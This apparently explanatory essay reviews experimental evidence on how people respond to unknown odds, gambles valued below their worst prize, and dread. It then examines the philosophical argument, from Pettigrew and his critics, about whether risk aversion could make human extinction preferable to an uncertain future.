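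These experiments mostly asked people to choose between two gambles. Asking people to compare each gamble with a sure loss is a better test of whether unknown odds lead them to accept the sure loss. *Off the charts* (l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues, 2018) did this with 2,939 students in 30 countries. The students had a chance between 1/8 and 7/8 of losing the local equivalent of €20 from money the researchers had given them.

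One urn held eight balls numbered 1 to 8. The other also held eight, but some numbers could be missing and others repeated. For each gamble, students marked where on a list of sure losses they would switch between paying and gambling. They valued the known and unknown gambles in separate parts of the experiment, and the difference between the two values measures what they would pay to avoid ambiguity.

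On average, students would accept a sure loss about €0.70 larger to avoid unknown odds. For bets they could win, they would give up about €1.70. They were most averse to unknown odds when the loss was unlikely. The estimates imply that students would pay about €1.40 extra when the chance of losing was 1/8, and almost nothing when it was 7/8. At 7/8, they showed a slight preference for unknown odds, but it wasn't statistically significant.

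In most countries, students were somewhat averse to ambiguity about losses. Those in Peru, Tunisia and Britain may have been neutral, and those in Nigeria were ambiguity-seeking. The differences between individuals were much larger, and the best model explained only 3 percent of them. l'Haridon and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, because people react more strongly to ambiguity when they see known and unknown odds side by side. But an average effect of €0.70 on a loss of €20 would mostly change the decisions of people who were nearly indifferent between the sure loss and the gamble.

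The effect on unlikely losses was larger in a US survey about insurance (Gandhi, Samek and Serrano-Padial, 2025, *Attitudes Toward Uncertain Risks*). A preliminary version of the paper, *Uncertainty and the Demand for Insurance* (2021), describes the survey in detail. In a representative sample of households, more than 4,000 people each owned an imaginary machine that would earn them $5 in real money unless it was damaged. They stated the most they would pay to insure it fully. Sometimes they knew the exact chance of damage, such as 10 percent, and sometimes only a range around it, such as 1 to 19 percent.

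When people knew the odds, they paid more than the expected loss if damage was unlikely and less once its chance passed about 60 percent. Giving them a range instead of an exact chance raised what they would pay, in some cases by as much as the expected loss itself. For a 10 percent chance of losing $5, an increase of that size would be 50 cents. The increase shrank as damage became more likely.

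These results support half of the pattern. When a loss is unlikely, not knowing the odds makes people more willing to pay a sure amount to avoid it. But that amount is small compared with the loss, so people are insuring against an unlikely loss rather than resigning themselves to the full one.

Complexity may explain the extra payments better than missing information does. Half of the participants learned that every number in the range was equally likely, so they could work out that a range of 1 to 19 percent amounts to a 10 percent chance. They still paid about as much extra as people who knew only the range. Ranges may confuse people, and confused people tend to overpay for protection against unlikely losses. But confusion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when Gandhi and colleagues tested whether people could combine odds in this way, those who passed responded to ranges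 much as the others did.

Gandhi and colleagues also found that people who paid more to avoid known risks tended to pay less extra when the odds were unknown. An error in someone's price for the known risk could create this link by itself, because it raises one measure and lowers the other, so the researchers applied a statistical correction for it. But Dimmock and colleagues found a weak link in the opposite direction, and Kocher and colleagues found none. We therefore can't assume that a cautious person will be especially troubled by unknown odds.

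### What happens when experts disagree?

A dispute among experts differs somewhat from an urn with an unknown mix. *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs* (2012) distinguishes advice that is vague from advice that conflicts. Advice is vague when, for example, two experts agree that the chance of a disaster is between 20 and 80 percent, and it conflicts when one says 20 percent and the other says 80. If a person considers every probability from 20 to 80 percent possible in both cases, the alpha-maxmin rule gives the same answer. But people may react differently when experts contradict each other.

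How people react depends on why they treat unknown odds differently from known ones. Trautmann and van de Kuilen found mixed evidence about the psychological causes, and the leading explanations lead to different predictions about disputed catastrophes.

#### People may not tell unknown likelihoods apart

When the odds are unclear, people tend to treat every chance as if it were closer to 50–50 than it is. Dimmock and colleagues tested this with boxes that held 10 colors in unknown proportions. If every color were equally likely, a bet on one color would have a 10 percent chance of winning, and a bet on nine would have a 90 percent chance. On average, respondents treated the first like a known 24 percent chance and the second like a known 71 percent chance.

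Li and colleagues separate this insensitivity from a dislike of ambiguity. They plot the matching probability against the chance that someone neutral about ambiguity would assign to each event. If the line is too flat, people struggle to tell likelihoods apart, which Li and colleagues regard as a problem of understanding. If the bets offer gains and the whole line is too low, people dislike ambiguity.

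Poor discrimination could produce the whole pattern for losses, even in someone who neither likes nor dislikes ambiguity. Dimmock and colleagues estimate that when a neutral person would assign a chance of 10 percent, the average American considers anything from 6 to 46 percent possible. The range is lopsided because there is more room above 10 percent than below it. Someone with an α of 0.5 takes the midpoint, 26 percent, and so looks averse to ambiguity about an unlikely loss. For a 90 percent chance, the range runs from 54 to 94 percent and the midpoint is 74 percent. The same person then looks ambiguity-seeking, because they treat the loss as less likely than a neutral person would.

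Suppose some experts put the chance of a disaster at 1 percent and others put it at 20 percent. On this account, the public will tend to treat the disaster as likelier than the experts' average and will pay more to prevent it. If the estimates are 70 and 99 percent instead, people will tend to overestimate the chance of escape and be more willing to gamble on it. People therefore become less willing to accept a sure loss as the disaster becomes likelier, which is the opposite of resignation.

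The effect may be weaker outside the laboratory. When Li and colleagues replaced the urn with questions about which Indian district a child came from or which virus had caused a disease, people distinguished better between likelihoods and their choices were closer to neutral toward ambiguity. However, all of these bets involved possible gains rather than losses.

#### People may feel less informed than others

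Chen argues that Ellsberg's problems resemble a trade with someone who knows more, because the experimenter usually knows, or could know, what is in the urn. A used-car buyer is wise to be wary when only the seller knows the car's history, and people may apply the same rule to urns. When Chen had other participants fill the urn, so that the experimenter no longer had an advantage, people preferred the unknown odds.

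Other attempts to remove the advantage have had mixed results. Chen describes an experiment in which other participants filled the urn and ambiguity aversion vanished. In another, Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets decided the mix by letting balls fall through a board of nails. Student volunteers had hammered in the nails without knowing what the board was for, so nobody could have planned the result. Most participants were still ambiguity-averse. Chen suspects that hearing the researchers wanted the mix to be unpredictable put them off.

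Feeling knowledgeable can also make people seek ambiguity. Chip Heath and Amos Tversky found that how willing people were to bet on their own judgment, rather than on an equally likely chance event, depended on how well they knew the subject. Li and colleagues give the example of basketball fans, who preferred unknown odds when the bet was about basketball but would still avoid them for most other subjects.

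If this explanation is right, people who believe that a company or a government is hiding what it knows about a danger will be more inclined to take a sure loss. Ambiguity aversion should weaken when experts argue in public and clearly don't know the answer either, because then nobody has a secret advantage. But a dispute could also strengthen it if it reminds people that both sides understand the subject far better than they do. People who consider themselves experts should be the most willing to gamble.

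#### People may fear blame

People may avoid bets with unknown odds because losing one could make them look foolish, whereas they can blame a lost coin toss on bad luck. L'Haridon and colleagues promised their participants anonymity partly because earlier work suggested that scrutiny makes people more ambiguity-averse. In a 2008 experiment, Stefan Trautmann, Ferdinand Vieider and Peter Wakker offered people one of two DVDs as a prize and let them keep secret which one they wanted. Nobody else could tell whether they had won or lost, and their ambiguity aversion disappeared. Chen objects that the emphasis on secrecy may have made participants more aware of who knew what, so the experiment may not have isolated the fear of blame.

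Fear of blame should matter most to people who decide on behalf of others. An official who accepts a moderate, certain cost can show that it was budgeted, while one who relies on the more hopeful experts and turns out to be wrong may face an inquiry. But if the sure option is itself a disaster, officials may also be blamed for giving up, so fear of blame could lead them to gamble instead. Citizens who answer an anonymous survey have much less reason to fear blame, so their answers may be a poor guide to what officials would do. Extinction would leave nobody to hold an inquiry, so an official who thought only about blame would have little reason to avoid a gamble that ends in either success or extinction.

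## Does anyone choose the worst outcome for certain over a chance of escape?

Good evidence that people choose the worst outcome for certain over a chance of escape is hard to find. The best-known apparent example is a series of experiments in which people would pay less for a gamble than for the worst prize it could give them. Later studies attribute much of that result to confusing instructions and an odd way of selling gift cards. Seriously ill people sometimes turn down a last chance of survival, but usually because taking it would mean giving something up or could leave them in a state they consider worse than death.

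### Why the theories favor the gamble

Suppose a gamble offers a probability p of escape and otherwise ends in doom. Its expected utility is

EU = p × u(escape) + (1 − p) × u(doom) = u(doom) + p × [u(escape) − u(doom)]

Certain doom has a utility of u(doom). A gamble that offers escape with probability p, and doom otherwise, has an expected utility of u(doom) + p[u(escape) − u(doom)]. Since escape is better than doom, the part in square brackets is positive, and the gamble is better whenever p is above zero. Risk aversion can shrink the difference between u(escape) and u(doom), but it can't reverse their order.

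Prospect theory also predicts that people will take the chance of escape, because it gives slim chances more weight than their probability warrants. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula for losses, a certain loss has a weight of 1 and a 99 percent chance of the same loss has a weight of about 0.945, so a 1 percent chance of escape makes the outlook about 5.5 percent less bad.

Certain doom doesn't become the better option when the odds of escape are unknown, either. Suppose doom is worth −100, escape is worth 0, and the chance of escape could be anything from zero to 1/3. For a fairly pessimistic person with an α of 0.7, the alpha-maxmin rule values the gamble at 0.7 × (−100) + 0.3 × (−66.7), or about −90. The two options tie only under the cautious rule, where α is 1.

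The argument depends on three premises:

1. Doom is the worst thing that can happen. If the attempt could leave someone in a state they consider worse than death, they do have something to lose.
2. The attempt costs nothing. Pain, money, lost time and months of dread all count as costs.
3. The chooser believes that escape is possible. Someone who is sure that p is zero sees two routes to the same end.

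If the second premise is false, the gamble may still be better, depending on the odds. With the utilities above, a 1/3 chance of escape is worth 33 units, which would justify a great deal of suffering. A 1 percent chance is worth only one unit, so a person could reasonably refuse an attempt that would cause two units of suffering.

### Gambles that seem worth less than their worst prize

Most theories of risky choice require a gamble's value to lie between the values of its best and worst outcomes, as *The Uncertainty Effect* (Gneezy, List and Wu, 2006) points out. Its experiments seemed to show that people break this rule. *Paying for What You'll Like?* (Moon, 2015) gives the best-known figures. People would pay about $38 on average for a $50 bookstore gift certificate, but only about $28 for a lottery ticket that was sure to win either a $50 or a $100 certificate, with equal chances.

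The stakes are much lower with a gift certificate, but the choice has the same structure as one between certain doom and a chance of escape, because the lottery can't end worse than the sure option. If uncertainty alone can make people value a better deal at $10 less, perhaps it could also make a chance of rescue less attractive than no chance. Uri Simonsohn, who later criticized Oprea's experiment with boxes, called this "direct risk aversion," a dislike of uncertainty itself, regardless of how good or bad the outcomes are.

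Several research teams have since found the effect. George Newman and Daniel Mochon found it even when both certificates were worth $50 and came from different bookstores, so fear of missing out on the bigger prize can't fully explain it.

In most of these studies, however, one group valued the certificate and another valued the lottery, so nobody knowingly valued the lottery below its worst prize. In Doron Sonsino's online experiment, described by Rydval, Ortmann and colleagues in *How certain is the uncertainty effect?* (2009), the same participants bid for three gift certificates and then for lotteries between pairs of them, with their earlier bids in view. In almost 12 percent of cases they bid less for a lottery than for either of its prizes, and 27 percent of participants did so at least once. Rydval and colleagues suspect that the auction or the long description of the draw confused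 some of these participants.

#### Did people understand the lottery?

Someone who reads about "a 50 percent chance" of one certificate and "a 50 percent chance" of another may think there are two separate draws and that they could win nothing. For that person, the lottery is worse than a sure $50 certificate.

Gideon Keren and Martijn Willemsen asked participants whether they were certain to win at least the smaller prize in a lottery. Only 29 to 43 percent answered correctly after a purely verbal description, compared with 69 to 87 percent when the description mentioned a coin flip or a spinner. Only participants who answered incorrectly seemed to value the lottery at less than its smaller prize.

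Moon reports that Simonsohn objected that the true-or-false question was confusing, and that Keren and Willemsen removed people who failed it from the lottery group but not from the other group. Careless people may give low prices for everything, so removing them from only one group could bias the comparison. When Simonsohn asked a simpler multiple-choice question, 92 percent correctly identified the lowest prize, and nobody thought it was zero. But as Rydval and colleagues note, he didn't ask anyone in that experiment to price the $50 certificate alone, so the experiment can't show directly whether people who understood the lottery undervalued it.

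Rydval and colleagues tried to make the gamble almost impossible to misunderstand. In front of students in Prague, an experimenter put two gift certificates into a bag, one worth twice as much as the other, and showed how a person would draw one. On average, these students would pay 88 percent of the smaller certificate's face value for a draw from the bag, while others would pay 69 percent for the smaller certificate itself. With real money, the averages were 84 and 63 percent. The effect had reversed, with people valuing the gamble above its worst prize, as the theories predict.

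In the version with real money, students marked which prices on a list they would pay. According to Moon, Simonsohn has found that such lists eliminate the effect, perhaps because they make people think more analytically. But the lists can't explain the whole result, because students in the hypothetical version named their highest price instead. That comparison involved only 41 students, however.

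Ahler and Sood (2023), in *Is an Uncertain Prospect Less Preferred Than Its Worst Possible Outcome?*, changed the wording and asked people to choose between an imaginary $25 in cash and one of the alternatives below, instead of naming a price. The table shows how many took the cash in two surveys, with 674 and 814 attentive participants.

| Alternative to $25 in cash | First survey | Second survey |
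|---|---|---|
| A $50 gift card | 36.5% | 24% |
| A lottery for a $50 or a $100 card | 61.5% | 40% |
| The same lottery, with a sentence guaranteeing at least $50 | 44.7% | – |
| The same lottery, described as 50 of every 100 players winning each card | – | 21% |

The usual wording reproduced the effect in both surveys. The guarantee removed most of it, and the rest could have been due to chance. The description in terms of 100 players removed it completely, probably because it makes clear that everyone wins something.

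Ahler and Sood also let people choose a real bonus. Sixty-four percent took 25 cents in cash over a 50-cent gift card, but only 48 percent took the cash when a coin toss would decide whether the card was worth 50 cents or $1. Real stakes may have made people more careful, although this version also described the alternative as a gift card of uncertain value rather than a lottery. In another part of the study, some people chose between a $50 card and the lottery, which is the most direct test of whether anyone prefers the worst prize for certain. Ahler and Sood left that result out because they thought it would be hard to interpret.

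#### An odd way to buy a gift card

Simonsohn later abandoned the idea that uncertainty alone was responsible. Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2016), in *When Risk is Weird*, point out that earlier experiments compared an ordinary purchase, such as a gift card, with a very strange one, such as a coin flip that determines which gift card the buyer gets. A buyer who can't see the reason for such an arrangement may suspect a trick.

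The experiments separated oddness from risk by including a purchase that was odd but not risky. In one experiment, people imagined paying to open a locked box and take one of two $50 gift cards for different stores. Some were told the cards were labeled, so they could pick the one they wanted, and others were told the cards had no labels. Another experiment used tokens that people could exchange for a card. In these two experiments, people would pay about $39 to buy their less preferred card outright, but only about $26 for an unknown card from a box or a token. Most of the drop came from the oddness of the purchase. Across three experiments, people would pay about $28 on average when the purchase was odd but they knew what they would get.

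Their last experiment used real money and 219 people, one in 20 of whom had their decision carried out. On average, people would pay $38.70 for a $50 Amazon card and $30.48 for the same card in a locked box. They would pay $39.24 for one of two cards in a locked box, worth $50 and $100, that they couldn't tell apart. So when the locked box made both purchases equally odd, people would pay almost $9 more for the gamble than for its worst prize.

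Mislavsky and Simonsohn acknowledge that they never tested a purchase that was risky but not odd, so they can't rule out that risk also lowers prices in ordinary sales. But their explanation could also account for why someone might refuse a real offer of rescue. A person who can't see why a stranger is offering a cure may suspect that it won't work or will do harm, in which case either the third premise or the first doesn't hold.

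#### Prices are harsher than other measures

Dislike of uncertainty itself may not explain why people sometimes pay less for a gamble than for its worst outcome. Moon asked 303 people to watch trailers for two films and say which they would rather see. On average, they would pay $5.14 for a ticket to the film they liked less, but only $2.56 for a lottery between the two. Yet they expected to enjoy the lottery more, rating it 5.3 out of 7 compared with 3.8 for the less-liked film. The effect also appeared when the chance of getting the better film was only 1 percent, so it isn't limited to coin flips. *The Uncertain Value of Uncertainty* (Moon and Nelson, 2019) reports that the effect appeared in prices that people had to come up with themselves, but not in ratings, choices or how long people would wait. Choices in Ahler and Sood's surveys did show it, but only with the ambiguous wording.

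Nearly all of this research concerns prizes. In the experiment closest to a choice involving certain doom, Moon asked 602 people to imagine working in a dormitory where they might have to wash dishes for 20 people or clean three bathroom stalls after a weekend of use. Some said how much they would dislike a task, and others said how much they would have to be paid to do it.

| | Dishes | Bathroom | Even chance of either |
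|---|---|---|---|
| Average dislike, out of 11 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| Average pay demanded | $34 | $193 | $563 |
| Median pay demanded | $20 | $100 | $100 |

On average, people demanded almost three times as much pay for the lottery as for cleaning the bathroom for certain, leaving out one person who demanded $200,000 for the bathroom. The median was $100 for both, so a few very large demands must have raised the lottery average, and the difference doesn't show that most people considered the lottery worse. Demanding $100 for the lottery also makes sense for someone who wants enough money to cover the worse job. People rated the lottery between the two tasks, as we would expect for a chance of getting either one.

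### Is waiting for pain worse than pain?

The other evidence that people might prefer certain doom comes from research on distress. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) had 45 people play a computer game. In each of 320 rounds, players saw one of two rocks and predicted whether a snake was under it. If there was one, they received a painful electric shock. The chance of a snake changed every 26 to 38 rounds, so players had to keep learning the odds.

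De Berker and colleagues used each player's predictions to estimate how likely that player thought a shock was. They measured uncertainty as p × (1 − p), where p is that estimated probability. This gives 0.25 when the chance of a shock is 50 percent, 0.09 at 90 percent and zero when a shock is certain. After accounting for how many shocks players had just received, the researchers found that players reported more stress when uncertainty was higher, for example when they thought a shock was as likely as not rather than almost certain. Players also sweated more and their pupils widened when uncertainty was higher.

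But the players couldn't choose whether to run the risk, so the experiment doesn't show that any of them would have preferred a sure shock. Suppose a shock is as bad as losing 10 points. A 50 percent chance of a shock is then as bad as losing 5 points on average, plus the stress of not knowing. If that stress is as bad as losing 3 points, the total is 8, and a sensible person will take the chance even though it is more stressful than a sure shock. The sure shock is better only if the stress is worse than losing 5 points.

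For someone to prefer certain harm, the stress of uncertainty generally has to outweigh the harm multiplied by the chance of escaping it. That is possible when the harm is a brief shock, but much less likely when it is death. Players whose stress followed the uncertainty more closely were better at predicting the snakes, which suggests that stress may help people learn about a threat.

#### Getting it over with

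People sometimes choose more pain to avoid waiting. In 2006, Gregory Berns and colleagues found that some people would take a stronger electric shock soon rather than wait for a weaker one. In *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, participants chose between real, moderately painful shocks at different delays. Of 33 people, 26 preferred the same pain sooner and would accept more pain to bring it forward. Participants in a second experiment made similar choices about imaginary dental appointments. The preference for sooner pain grew as the delay got longer, but eventually leveled off. *Social discounting of pain* describes choosing pain sooner as getting it "out of the way."

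People in these experiments chose when to receive a shock they could not avoid. Waiting added dread, so taking the shock early could be the better option in every respect. Testing whether people prefer certain pain to possible pain would require a choice between a sure shock now and a later draw in which they might escape it.

People who hate waiting can often shorten the wait without giving up their chance of escape. Golman, Gurney and Loewenstein (2020), in *Information Gaps for Risk and Ambiguity*, mention an experiment by Armin Falk and Florian Zimmermann in which people faced a risk of painful shocks. They generally preferred to learn their fate all at once rather than gradually. This suggests that they wanted the uncertainty to end soon, not that they wanted the shocks. Getting a bad outcome over with also makes less sense for death than for a dental appointment, because the person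 won't be alive to feel relieved.

Golman and colleagues argue that people avoid gambles largely because they dislike thinking about unanswered questions. In their theory, people care about their beliefs as well as outcomes, so a gamble can be unpleasant even if its outcome turns out no worse. Someone might therefore refuse a last chance to escape just to stop wondering whether it will work. But some open questions are pleasant to think about. Lottery players often like to spread out their draws, perhaps to savor the possibility of winning. A chance of rescue can bring both hope and dread, and the theory doesn't predict which will be stronger.

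### Patients who turn down a last chance

Seriously ill people face choices much closer to certain doom than those in laboratory experiments. In 2002, Terri Fried and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on interviews with 226 people aged 60 or older who had a limited life expectancy because of cancer, heart failure or lung disease. The interviewers asked patients whether they would accept various treatments if they would otherwise die.

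When the treatment was easy to bear and would restore their current health, nearly 99 percent said they would accept it. About 11 percent of these people would refuse if the treatment were much more burdensome, with a long hospital stay and invasive procedures, for example. For them, the second premise failed because trying to survive had become too burdensome. About three-quarters would refuse if they would survive with severe physical impairment, and almost nine in ten would refuse if the impairment were cognitive. Most of them evidently considered such a life worse than death, so the first premise failed.

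Fried and colleagues also varied the odds of a bad result. Patients became less willing to accept treatment as those odds rose, but more of them would risk death than impairment. Dominance explains the difference, because a patient who will die without treatment loses little if the treatment kills them but can lose a great deal, in their own view, if it leaves them severely impaired.

Some patients turned down treatment as the risk of death grew, even though refusing it also meant death. This is the closest thing in the interviews to a preference for certain doom. But even the easiest treatment in the study carried some burden, and a small burden can outweigh a very small chance of survival.

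The same reasoning applies to experimental drugs. The first trials of a new cancer drug mainly test what dose people can tolerate, and most participants' tumors don't shrink. A dying patient who joins one may spend some of their last weeks in a clinic and suffer side effects, or die sooner. Someone who would rather spend that time at home isn't choosing the worst outcome for certain, because dying after weeks of failed treatment would be worse. Another patient may refuse because they don't believe the drug can work, in which case the third premise fails. To change that patient's mind, a doctor would need evidence that the drug has helped someone, and a higher tolerance for uncertainty would make no difference.

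## Could it be rational to prefer certain extinction to an uncertain future?

Preferring certain extinction could be rational if some possible futures are worse than extinction. The dominance argument for gambling then fails, because humanity could end up worse off by surviving, just as a patient could by surviving in a state worse than death. Whether extinction is better than survival depends on how likely and how bad those futures are, and on how cautious the chooser is.

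### Pettigrew's argument

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* Longtermists think the most urgent global priorities are to make sure that humanity has a long future and to make that future good. They usually argue that reducing the risk of extinction does more good on average than anything else, because so many people could live in the future. Pettigrew grants their view of which outcomes are good but questions their rule for choosing when the outcome is uncertain. His argument has four premises:

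1. The morally right choice is the one that the correct theory of rational choice recommends, once we measure outcomes by how good they are morally.
2. The correct theory lets people give worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify.
3. People should use their own attitude to risk in moral choices, as long as it is reasonable.
4. A long future might be wonderful or terrible, and a moderately risk-averse person who weighs these possibilities will find it better to make extinction more likely than less likely.

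It follows that a moderately risk-averse donor should give to a charity that works towards a peaceful end to humanity. A second version uses a combination of everyone's attitudes to risk, weighted towards the more cautious, instead of the donor's own. Under this version, all donors should give to such a charity.

Pettigrew doesn't want anyone to act on this conclusion. He expects many readers to find it so absurd that they reject one of the assumptions behind it, such as the longtermists' measure of goodness or the idea that only outcomes matter. He remains agnostic about what we should conclude.

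### Risk-weighted expected utility

The theory of choice in the argument is risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed as an alternative to expected utility theory. For a gamble with two possible outcomes, the formula is

REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

where p is the probability of the better outcome. The chooser starts with the worse outcome, which is guaranteed as a minimum, and adds the possible improvement, weighted by r(p). The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person is risk-averse, because squaring makes every probability between 0 and 1 smaller. When there are more than two outcomes, the chooser climbs from the worst to the best and weights each step by r of the probability of getting at least that far.

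Pettigrew gives the example of a birdwatcher who can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Each new species gives her the same pleasure, so the gamble is worth 50 on average. If she weights probabilities by r(p) = p², the gamble is worth only 25 to her, so she takes the sure 49. He thinks that choice is perfectly rational.

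Suppose extinction is worth 0, and survival has a 0.6 chance of leading to a good future worth +100 and a 0.4 chance of leading to a bad one worth −100.

1. The expected utility of survival is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) = +20, so survival is better than extinction.
2. With r(p) = p², the weight on the improvement is 0.6² = 0.36. Survival is then worth −100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28, so extinction is better.

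The ranking changes as the bad future becomes less likely.

| Chance of the bad future | Expected utility of survival | Risk-weighted value with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +20 | −28 |
| 30% | +40 | −2 |
| 20% | +60 | +28 |
| 10% | +80 | +62 |

With the risk function r(p) = p², survival is better than extinction when the chance of the bad future is below about 29 percent. That threshold rises to about 37 percent with a milder risk function, r(p) = p^1.5, and to 50 percent for a person who maximizes expected utility.

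Mogensen (2022) reports in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that Buchak thinks caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. If we extend that attitude to other probabilities with a function of the same type, and the good and bad futures are equally extreme, the switch from preferring survival to preferring extinction comes when a bad future is roughly 24 percent likely. So even a very cautious person should prefer survival if a good future is about 80 percent likely.

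### Are the bad futures likely enough?

In Pettigrew's own model, a terrible future is much less likely than this, but a wonderful one is also very unlikely. One unit of value is a year of extremely happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people at a time for a billion years | 10 billion billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling, or happy but shorter | 100 billion | About 99% |
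| Extinction within a century | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable: 10 billion people at a time for a billion years | −10 billion billion | 1 in 10 million |

The long happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, so survival has a much higher expected utility than extinction. A donation that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 is worth about a billion years of excellent life on average.

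With r(p) = p^1.5, however, the weight of the happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while that of the miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 6.7 million. The miserable future then counts nearly five times as much as the happy one. The donor should therefore try to make extinction more likely, and making it certain would be even better.

Pettigrew finds that this result holds whatever the initial probability of extinction, and even if the happy future is up to 2.5 times as valuable as he assumed. But it depends heavily on the happy future being very unlikely. Suppose the happy future has a 10 percent chance and the miserable one a 0.1 percent chance, so that the first is still 100 times as likely. With the same attitude to risk, the happy future gets a weight of about 3.2 percent and the miserable one about 0.15 percent, and survival is clearly better.

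The result also depends on how likely the miserable future is. In the comments on *Longtermism risk and extinction*, a version of the paper that Pettigrew posted online, one reader doubted that the probability could be as high as 1 in 10 million, because rulers powerful enough to stop miserable people from killing themselves could presumably make them happy instead. Pettigrew replied that miserable people might go on living for other reasons, such as hope or a sense of duty to others. He agreed that the result was fairly sensitive to this probability, but said that greater risk aversion could make up for a lower probability.

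That is true only if the miserable future is likely enough. If it were 1,000 times less likely, the middling future would outweigh it for anyone with an ordinary degree of risk aversion, because the middling future is worth 100 billion and almost certain to happen. Nobody can estimate the chance of a billion years of misery to within a factor of 1,000, so we can't use the model to determine whether a cautious person should prefer extinction.

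Not knowing the odds can make extinction look better. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* distinguishes this ambiguity aversion from the wish to avoid the worst outcomes. Suppose the chance of the bad future in the two-outcome example is somewhere between 20 and 60 percent. The expected utility of survival then ranges from +60 to −20. Under the alpha-maxmin rule, where α is the weight given to the worst case, a person with an α above 0.75 will prefer extinction.

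#### Other ways to avoid a bad future

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object that people who fear a miserable future can work to prevent the misery instead, for instance by trying to reduce the risk of permanent totalitarianism or to end war and factory farming. Whatever one's attitude to risk, a given reduction in the chance of a miserable future is better if it makes a good future more likely than if it makes extinction more likely.

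In the two-outcome example with r(p) = p², survival initially has a value of −28. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from the bad future to the good one raises that value to −2, while moving them to extinction instead raises it only to −15. But certain extinction has a value of 0, which is still slightly better than −2. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh don't rule out that extinction now would be better than extinction later if those were our only options, but they deny that we have only those two.

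Buchak used the same theory to reach a very different conclusion. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), she argued in a lecture that we should choose reducing the risk of extinction over improving the health of people alive today. A cautious person will try to prevent extinction if it is among the worst outcomes they have in mind, but may welcome it if they are thinking of something worse.

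### Should extinction count as zero?

In the two-outcome example, extinction has a value of 0 even though it may involve billions of deaths. Pettigrew avoids this problem by imagining a charity that can end humanity peacefully and painlessly.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that anyone could guarantee extinction. Even Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, expects to fail, because everyone would have to stop having children. The more realistic methods, such as war or biological weapons, would cause great suffering. They could also fail to kill everyone and leave the survivors in a worse world, so an attempt to rule out a miserable future might make one more likely.

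Counting the deaths could easily change the ranking in the two-outcome example. If we subtract 30 for them from the value of extinction, that value falls to −30, just below the risk-weighted value of survival.

In Pettigrew's model, the suffering and deaths of everyone alive make almost no difference. If eight billion people suffered as badly as possible for 10 years before dying, the value of extinction would fall by 80 billion units. But with r(p) = p^1.5, certain extinction is better than carrying on as we are by about 1.1 trillion units. The model already counts the years of life these people would lose, since it values each future by the life it contains. If it seems monstrous that their suffering and deaths could matter so little, the problem lies in adding up happiness over a billion years, or in judging a killing only by its results. An opponent can therefore accept risk aversion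 and still reject the conclusion.

There are other reasons to give extinction a value below zero. Handfield argues in *A good exit* that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. People might also think the existence of intelligent beings is good in itself, however their lives go. This would raise the value of every long future, including the miserable one.

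Pettigrew replies that we value humanity for what people can do, such as create art and care for one another, and that the people in a miserable future never get to do these things. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* (2024) also argues against giving humanity a value beyond the welfare of future people. But people who cherish humanity for its own sake don't have to accept either argument, and they can reasonably assign extinction a value well below zero.

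On the other hand, the worst suffering may be more bad than the greatest happiness is good. If the bad future in the two-outcome example is worth −200 instead of −100, survival has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−200) = −20. Extinction is then better even for someone who isn't risk-averse.

### Whose attitude to risk should decide?

A person who chooses extinction chooses for everyone, whereas the birdwatcher risks only her own holiday. Billions of people might prefer an uncertain future, and it isn't obvious why one cautious donor should overrule them.

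Pettigrew's second version tries to deal with this by considering other people's attitudes to risk. He imagines a climber leading a group of eight who are roped together. If she continues, they may reach the summit or be badly injured. Five of them would want to go on and three would want to turn back, but she can't consult them. He thinks she should turn back, which suggests that we should give extra weight to cautious people's attitudes when our choices could harm others. Buchak goes further, and thinks that if we don't know a person's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as if they had the most cautious reasonable attitude.

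Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a more natural explanation is that the leader shouldn't put people at serious risk of harm without their consent. This explanation doesn't support the case for extinction, because the climbers lose only a view by going down, whereas most ways of ending humanity would do terrible harm to people who never agreed to it.

Mogensen argues that Pettigrew's method doesn't respect people's attitudes to risk. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other nothing. If both have the risk function r(p) = p², each values the toss at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. But the toss is certain to raise their total welfare from 10 to 11, so a rule that applies their risk function to total welfare recommends it, even though both people would rather not take it.

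Pettigrew discusses a similar case and replies that if only total welfare matters, any plausible theory of choice will pick the option with the higher total. This is a good defense of maximizing total welfare, but as Mogensen points out, anyone who uses it gives up the idea that we are being cautious out of respect for the people affected.

Deferring to people who don't exist yet is even harder, because our choices affect who they will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone deciding when to have a child. A child born soon would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up to be cautious. A different child, born 10 years later, would be sure of a fairly satisfying life but would grow up to love risk. The parent makes the wrong choice by the standards of whichever child is born, because the cautious child's standards favor waiting and the bold child's favor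 not waiting. Extinction raises the same problem in an extreme form, because the future people whose caution is supposed to justify it would never exist.

### Is this kind of caution rational?

The main evidence for Buchak's theory is that the usual choices in the Allais paradox seem reasonable. A review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three responses to these choices. We can call them irrational, describe the outcomes more fully so that expected utility theory fits, or give up expected utility theory, as Buchak does.

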